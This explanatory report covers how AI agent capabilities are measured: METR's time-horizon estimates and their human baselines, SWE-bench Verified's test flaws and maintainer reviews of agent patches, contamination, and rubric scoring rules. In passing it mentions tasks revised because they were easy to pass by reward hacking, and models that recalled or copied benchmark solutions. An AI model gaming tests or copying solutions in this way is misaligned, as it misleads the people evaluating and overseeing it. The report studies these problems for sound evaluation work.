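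Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias but had reasons to drop the failures. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors, although METR would pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low for the same reasons.

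Many of the longest tasks have no measured human time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the expanded version from January 2026, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, experts estimated the times for 29% of all 228 tasks. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of individual measured times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore take three hours.

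Even an accurately measured completion time depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Agents succeeded about as often as METR's curves predict from the contractors' times, and less often than the curves predict from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, rather than by someone who knows the project.

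In 2025, Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines after reviewing 115 of them and finding many too weak or too poorly documented to support comparisons between people and AI. Its items include who took part, how the evaluators recruited them, whether people and AI systems worked under the same conditions, and how uncertain the human results are.

METR handles much of its human baseline well. It describes its participants and their pay, gives people and agents the same instructions, and publishes its analysis code and data. It handles uncertainty less well, because its published error margins treat each task's human time as exact. The baseline is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Improving it would be expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

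### What changes when the analysis changes

Several groups have recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published a reanalysis that takes account of the uncertainty in human times. This table compares its main results with two changes that METR's researchers made themselves:

| Change | Effect on horizons | Effect on doubling time |
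|---|---|---|
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50% (Kwa and colleagues) | 4 to 6 times shorter | 204 days instead of 207 |
| Moving to the 228-task version (METR) | Between 57% lower and 55% higher | 131 days instead of 165, for models since 2023 |
| Counting failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28% to 47% higher | Less than 10% |
| Making all human times too long or too short by the typical difference between people (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times longer or shorter | Less than 10% |

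The doubling time in the last row is stable because it depends on the ratios between agents' horizons. If every task is really twice as long as METR estimates, every agent's horizon doubles too. A model whose horizon was four times as long as its predecessor's still has that lead, so the chart moves up without becoming steeper.

An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. If they did, the times recorded for long tasks are shorter than an average professional would need. The newest models' horizons depend most on long tasks, so METR would be underestimating those horizons more than the older models', and progress would be faster than the chart shows.

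The change of tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass by reward hacking. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Measured progress became faster because weaker models' time horizons fell while stronger models' rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions of the suite measure slightly different things.

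A few tasks can also greatly change one model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on the full set but just over seven hours when METR left out the publicly available tasks. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where the pass mark is the human average. For example, Opus 4.6 passed the chatbot task every time, while the previous model had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. The research note suggests that the model is simply very good at optimization.

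Some corrections lower the horizons of the strongest models. When human times are noisy, the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times METR has overestimated. METR's best guess is that removing this noise would cut recent models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. Fitting other plausible curve shapes lowers them by up to 35%. Counting failed attempts raises horizons, so the current estimates could be too high or too low overall.

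Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal ratios of human time represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. METR's formula treats going from 3 minutes to 30 as the same increase in difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian replace this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models in the data, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. A model that can do most two-minute tasks so needs little further improvement to do many 30-minute ones, and its horizon can jump quickly. A further tenfold increase in the horizon takes much more improvement.

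Their method predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's does. They don't dispute the exponential growth in the chart, but a rise in horizon from 4 minutes to 15 may reflect only a small gain in ability. Today's best models are well past this range, so the finding mainly affects how to read the older part of the chart.

By early 2026 the larger problem was a shortage of hard tasks. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

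### The November 2026 update

In response, METR created a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 20, 2026) reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks. The paper estimates that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

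The update also includes work that software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

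METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to judge whether one would be useful, but they are a small group from one organization, and their judgments may partly reflect METR's priorities. Like the contest-winner pass mark in the previous section, a score of zero for every model doesn't show any differences between the models, although Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Interpreting the zero also requires knowing how often the same researchers would accept a skilled person's design without knowing who wrote it.

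Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on open-world evaluations cited at the start, told MIT Technology Review that more creative evaluations were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on how often agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. An agent succeeds if it finishes the task without anyone stepping in. The first two rows below show the success rates given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For the last two rows, a rough calculation draws METR's curve through those rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

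| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in the data. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. As The Rundown AI points out, researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

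Success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single horizon for all research work averages over these differences.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues from this data and similar figures from Google that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He finds that METR-style estimates of 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the strongest models available on September 1, he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies an OpenAI horizon of about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in the table.

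The long horizons in this comparison are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR didn't measure them. The 33-fold gap is nevertheless plausible. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter than 50% horizons, the 50% horizon of 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report corresponds to an 80% horizon of a little over five hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 133-fold gap is harder to defend, because it requires an 80% horizon as long as the longest 50% horizon that METR has measured.

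Much of the gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures may come from whose time sets the length of a task. METR mostly uses the time taken by people new to the project, while OpenAI uses the hours its own researchers would need. In METR's small test, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to do the same work. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's rates, so familiarity with the project could explain the whole gap. But the test covered only a handful of problems in one software project, and the ratio for AI research could be quite different.

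The tasks also differ in that METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and few of them penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Agents also score lower when experienced developers judge their code as a whole, as the next section describes.

Naam also responds to three objections, including that the Epoch index may not be the best measure to convert from and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't publicly settle whether Anthropic is that far ahead, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

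The third objection is that some tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. At least one person has completed each task in METR's benchmark, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there or find an improvement that doesn't exist. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. For an agent whose 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of its 50% horizon, this reduces the 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, but shortens the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete every possible request to reach 80%, so no real agent has an 80% horizon.

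A fixed share of requests that are impossible or too vague to complete would also explain why the implied 80% horizon barely moved between March and October. But so would a fixed rate of careless mistakes by the agents on easy tasks, which would be a real weakness. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to give people a sample of the failed tasks and see how many they could complete.

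Similar success rates can also support very different descriptions of what an agent can do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October curve gives an agent a 17% chance of completing a task that takes 24 hours, or three working days. The announcement and the curve are compatible if "can carry out" means that the agent sometimes succeeds, or if well-defined tasks are much easier for agents than the average request.

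## Software patches judged by tests and by maintainers

Before a software project accepts a code change, a maintainer usually reviews it, and may send back working code because it is hard to follow, lacks documentation or causes problems elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses automatic tests instead of this review. METR has measured how much difference that makes, most recently by asking the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the agents' work.

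### Hidden tests from the original fix

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, someone had reported a problem (an issue), a developer had proposed a code change to fix it (a pull request), and the project's maintainers had merged the change into the official code. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch.

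OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent, decide whether a patch passes. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. These tests come from the original pull request, so they were written to confirm one particular fix. The second set checks that the rest of the software still works. A patch must pass every test in both sets.

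OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an older, larger one. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped those with vague descriptions or tests that might reject a correct fix.

Tests like these check what the code does on the inputs the test writers thought of, not whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions, or comes with its own documentation and tests.

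### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, was a small first attempt to measure what the tests miss. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

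METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches, each for a different issue, and judged whether the project could merge them without substantial extra work. It could have merged none of them. The researchers scored five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
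| Major parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Important documentation is missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or long-winded code | 64% | 50% |

A patch passed only if it had none of the five problems, which is a demanding standard. But every patch had at least three of them, so all 15 would still have failed if METR had ignored missing tests and missing documentation.

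The main weakness is the small sample, since only four of the patches had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing patches were fit to merge, a reviewer would reject all four about one time in 16. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, who didn't maintain either project. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole job. A graded score would therefore have given these patches substantial partial credit.

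The issues came from an early 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%. METR thought the unfinished patches might help explain the slowdown. The trial's result no longer applies to current tools. METR tried to repeat the trial later in 2025, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

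### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four project maintainers reviewed 296 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and together these projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and served as a separate check.

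Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally work, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the fix. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

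METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automatic tests, because the usual checking software wouldn't run on the old code. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which were the most common problem among passing patches in the 2025 study.

### Correcting for the reviewers' own strictness

A maintainer who asks for changes may be reacting to a real fault or to a matter of taste. To separate the two, METR slipped 47 of the original human patches into the pile. All of them had been good enough for the project once, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure:

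corrected rate = share of the model's patches accepted / share of human patches accepted.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%.

METR reports that acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those two gaps imply roughly the following averages for the five models:

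| What counts as a pass | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| The patch passes all the hidden tests | 58% |
| It passes the tests and a maintainer accepts it | 23% |
| The same, corrected for the reviewers' strictness | 34% |

METR sums this up as roughly half of the passing patches being unfit to merge. The averages put it at a little over 40%.

METR's correction is a special case of the first section's formula for grading errors. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of sound patches and no unsound ones. If they also accept 10% of unsound patches, an observed rate of 34% would mean that (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the agents' patches were sound, and the correction's figure of 50% would be too high. The correction would instead understate the agents' share of sound patches if maintainers recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and accepted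 them for that reason.

The 68% is also an estimate from 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. For a model with 34% of its patches accepted, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 43% to 63%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

METR also tried a looser standard that passes any patch the maintainer considers more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches meet it. Under this standard, the uncorrected gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so some of the rejected patches needed only minor changes, but most of the gap remains.

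### Reasons for rejection and newer models

The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches fell into three groups: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Tests are meant to detect the first two problems, so a patch that passes every test without fixing the issue is a false pass even by the benchmark's own standard.

The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches failed to do the main job. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models.

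It isn't clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance grows as models improve. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the study provides no direct evidence about today's agents.

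The size of the gap is more secure, since it appears in all three projects. It was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. But Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large figure for pytest may partly reflect one person's standards. The gap looks even larger when converted into a time horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions.

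METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The study therefore measures how far a test score overstates the share of patches that are ready as submitted, but doesn't establish that the agents couldn't produce acceptable ones.

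### Would maintainers accept patches that fail?

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject. If maintainers would accept some of these patches, the real gap is smaller.

METR used the 31 patches that failed the tests to check whether the tests were rejecting valid patches. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one issue (3.7%). Correcting for that rate hardly changes the results. But METR didn't choose the patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

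A much larger test suggests the opposite. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two AI models the issue and the tests for every task in SWE-bench Verified and asked whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). In one of them, a date field in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. Resolving the issue only requires stopping the crash, but the test passes only if the field returns the exact text "0-0-0".

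Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for these tasks. The unrepaired code still had to fail the new tests, while the original fix and agents' patches that had passed the old tests still had to pass. Of 2,186 patches by 30 leading agents that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, 61% passed the loosened tests.

Not all of those patches are correct, because weakening any test lets more patches pass. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, and 29% of comparable patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

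A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for METR's result. Excluding tasks on which the two judges disagreed, the leading agents had 3,246 failed patches, of which 1,331 (41%) passed loosened tests. If 41% of the failed patches in METR's study also worked, and maintainers would have accepted them as often as the patches that passed, the corrected acceptance rate would rise from 34% to about 44% and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 14. The real change is probably smaller, since METR's models were mostly weaker than the leading agents and more of their failures were presumably genuine. Assuming that maintainers would reject every failed patch therefore exaggerates the gap somewhat, but it doesn't explain why they turned down so many patches that had passed.

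### Stronger tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, wrong patches that pass the tests. They started from 11,041 passing patches by the top 30 agents and had GPT-5 write additional tests in two stages. First, software identified the lines of code that the original fix affects, and GPT-5 wrote tests for the lines that no existing test ran. Then GPT-5 wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and wrote new tests to reject them.

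The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. When Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where a test required details of the original fix. They repaired those tests before calculating the results above. Excluding those 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%.

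Even Yu and colleagues' main example is open to argument. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches don't, and all 25 fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The bug would affect anyone with such a password, but there is nothing about numbers in the issue as Yu and colleagues summarize it. Aggarwal and Hu's judges might well have called the test overspecified.

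The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the overall score. The stronger tests lower a leading agent's score by 14.6 points on average, while the loosened tests would raise it by at most 7 to 12 points. An agent's score can therefore be about right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

Grading errors can change how agents rank. Dong and colleagues found that the strengthened tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across the top 30 agents. Neighboring agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Of the 18 neighboring pairs that had different scores, 8 change order under the corrected verdicts.

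The stronger tests reverse about as many pairs of agents as deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random, so the new order isn't necessarily closer to the true one. The order of neighboring agents was already mostly noise under the original tests. The stronger tests do help identify a smaller leading group, which has five agents. Under the original tests, 23 of the top 30 are statistically tied with the leader.

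Perfect tests wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the leading agents succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the top ten agents all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, leaving 164 to distinguish them. No two neighboring agents in the top 30 differ significantly. The harness, the software around the model, can affect scores more than the differences between top agents do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score varied by 29.8 points across nine harnesses, while the top 30 agents span 8.8 points.

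### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required patches to match details of the original code. For instance, one test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so the test crashes on a correct patch that uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. For example, one task for the mathematics library SymPy described only one of the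 three issues fixed in the original pull request, but its tests covered all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. An agent that failed exactly those would score 83.6%, so the best agents of the time had very little room for improvement.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions. The projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about each task, and all three could reproduce some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the original fix when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorized.

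Contamination distorts scores most where the tests are too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. If only one of two equally capable models has memorized the original fix, only that one passes such a task.

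Liu and colleagues looked for contamination by checking whether the top agents did better on older tasks, and found no clear relationship. This is weak evidence against contamination because every task is older than the models on the leaderboard, so a model could have trained on any of the tasks.

### The search for a replacement

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer but are also built from past changes to real projects and the tests that came with them. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers had found 34.1% broken. Strict tests and vague descriptions were again among the main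 causes, and some tests were so weak that incomplete fixes passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluation. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers from the freelance network Toptal designed, built and checked every task.

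FrontierCode is another new benchmark that tries to capture what a maintainer would object to. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The benchmark scores patches with hidden tests and a rubric, which is the maintainer's list of separate criteria a patch must meet before the project could merge it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-bench Pro, but it also sells a coding agent, so an outside check would be valuable. A human baseline like METR's would be valuable too, because if maintainers turn down a third of the human patches that their own projects once merged, a rubric that reflects one maintainer's standards may also fail many good patches.

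In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an AI agent follows experts' instructions to write tests suited to each submitted patch, so a fix with an unexpected function name can still pass. This should reduce the false fails that strict tests produce, but the verdict then depends on what the agent chooses to test. Separate quality measures compare the patch with the project's existing conventions.

None of these has yet become the common standard that SWE-bench Verified was, and newer tests still pass some defective work. An audit in *Veritas* (2026) added defects to correct solutions to tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a recent version of the command-line benchmark, and then ran the official tests on the altered versions. The tests passed a defective result in 6 of the 66 tasks.

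## Reports and workbooks that must satisfy every criterion

Evaluators can't run tests on a written report as they can on a software patch, so they usually use a rubric to grade work such as a market analysis or an answer to a question about a spreadsheet. FrontierCode also grades patches partly with a rubric. Experts write the criteria, a person or a model decides whether the work meets each one, and a rule turns those decisions into a result. The choice of rule makes a large difference. On *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows built by the AI company Apodex, one of the two leading agents averages 87.9 out of 100 but fully completes only 20.6% of the tasks.

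### One report under three rules

Rubric writers try to make each criterion narrow enough that two people would judge it the same way. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks, and the writers split every requirement until an expert could check each part in under 15 minutes. Gupta and Chandwani had their experts base criteria only on events that a grader can see in the agent's record, such as setting up the file of colors and fonts before building a web page's components.

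Suppose a charity asks an agent whether to renew the lease on its warehouse, and an expert writes a ten-point rubric:

- 3 points if the report recommends the option that the charity's records support
- 2 points if it gives the correct five-year cost of each option
- 2 points if it states the deadline for giving notice
- 1 point if it points out that the rent quoted in the request is out of date
- 1 point if it names the document behind each figure
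- 1 point if it is no longer than two pages

Here are four versions of the report under three common rules:

| What is wrong with the report | Weighted average | Cutoff of 7 points | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | Pass | Pass |
| It leaves out the name of one document | 0.9 | Pass | Fail |
| It recommends the wrong option | 0.7 | Pass | Fail |
| It gives wrong costs and omits the deadline | 0.6 | Fail | Fail |

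The weighted average gives all four reports different scores, but the charity must still decide which are usable. With the cutoff, a report with the wrong recommendation passes because its correct details make up for the error. Under a strict pass, which requires every criterion, that report fails, but so does one with a missing document name. An evaluator could avoid both problems by making a few criteria compulsory and applying a cutoff to the rest.

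OpenAI uses a cutoff to score the research questions in FrontierScience, a benchmark it announced in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). For *FrontierScience* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to write problems that should take a specialist at least three to five hours. Each problem has a ten-point rubric covering intermediate steps as well as the conclusion, and an answer succeeds with at least 7 points. The scientists calibrated their problems so that 7 or 8 points meant a successful solution, which is a better basis for a cutoff than choosing a round number afterwards. They also discarded or rewrote problems on which OpenAI's own models did well, so the benchmark is probably harder for those models than for others. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied for first at 25% on the 60 public questions.

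### Thirty criteria at 97%

If the criteria are independent, the probability of meeting all of them is the product of their individual probabilities, as with the 21 cell images in the first section. An agent that meets each of 30 criteria 97% of the time produces a strict pass in 40% of its reports (0.97³⁰). At 99% per criterion, it does so in 74% of them, so a two-point rise in the average score almost doubles the strict pass rate.

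Real criteria are rarely independent. An agent that opens an outdated copy of a file will get many figures wrong in the same report. Suppose this happens in 10% of reports, and the agent meets each criterion 79% of the time in those reports and 99% of the time in the rest. It still meets 97% of criteria on average, but 67% of its reports pass, instead of the 40% that would pass if the criteria were independent, because its errors are concentrated in reports that would have failed anyway.

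Conflicting criteria have the opposite effect. For example, a longer list is more likely to be complete but also more likely to include something that doesn't belong, so an agent that avoids one error tends to make the other. If reports are scored on thirty criteria and each criterion is met 97% of the time, the average report contains 0.9 errors. At one extreme, no report contains more than one error, so 90% of reports contain one and 10% pass. At the other, every error falls in the same 3% of reports and 97% pass. An average of 97% per criterion is therefore compatible with any strict pass rate from 10% to 97%.

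The criteria also differ in difficulty. An agent that always meets 29 criteria and meets the thirtieth one time in ten again averages 97% and passes 10% of the time, so a single faulty or unusually demanding criterion can determine the result. On FrontierChallenge's six tasks in electrochemistry and environmental science, the best average score is 94.9, yet no agent completed any of the six. The averages and pass rates can't show whether all the agents overlooked some difficult part of the science or some requirement is wrong.

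### Steady progress that looks sudden

Rules with a pass mark can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. This table shows what happens with 30 independent criteria as an agent gets steadily better at meeting them:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average score | Reports meeting at least 21 of 30 | Reports meeting all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 18% | About 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 59% | About 0% |
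| 80% | 80% | 94% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | About 100% | 4% |
| 95% | 95% | About 100% | 21% |
| 99% | 99% | About 100% | 74% |

A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent couldn't do the job at all and then suddenly learned how. From the column for 21 criteria alone, the same reader would place that change much earlier and see almost no progress after it.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that if a model's chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly with its size, its chance of getting a whole multi-digit sum right stays near zero for a long time and then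 climbs steeply. When they scored GPT-3 models by how many digits or other pieces of text were wrong, rather than by whether the whole answer was right, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two metrics, one of which required the answer to match exactly. They also made "emergence" appear in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

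Jason Wei, who had led the work on emergent abilities, replied that the harsh metric is often the one that matters, since people want every digit of a sum to be right. Du and colleagues gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found that on some tasks, even under a smooth metric, models performed no better than chance until their general ability to predict text passed a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that the metric could explain many of the reported jumps, so they had not ruled out real ones.

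For graded reports, the first reply and the original argument are both right. A client who needs every figure to be correct does see a sudden change when strict passes become common. But an evaluator who had also published average scores would have roughly predicted that change. Predicting it precisely would require knowing how the errors cluster, as the range from 10% to 97% shows.

### Workbook questions with complete answers

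In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) of Surge AI, a data company, apply the strict pass to 70 questions about workbooks and data files. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the questions as they would ask a colleague. Most of the workbooks have several sheets, and the agent has up to an hour to explore the file before answering in text. The questions have 791 criteria in total, about 11 each, and the model grader can open the file to check the answer.

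In 39 of the tasks, the rubric requires the answer to list every member of a set and nothing else. One question asks for the codes that identify patients who haven't left home for over four weeks, patients with arthritis, or both. The file contains eight codes for housebound patients. GPT-6 Astra listed only three codes, all correct, and didn't mention that the baseline form has no field for arthritis. It met four of the seven criteria, so it failed the task. That verdict seems fair, because a researcher who used the list would miss patients recorded only under the other five codes.

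Partial credit would be a poor measure of performance on this benchmark. Many criteria forbid an error or apply only if the answer mentions something, and a blank answer satisfies those automatically. By Garre and colleagues' counts, a blank answer meets about 263 of the 791 criteria, or 33%. It scores zero under strict pass/fail scoring because every rubric also requires at least one fact or a complete set.

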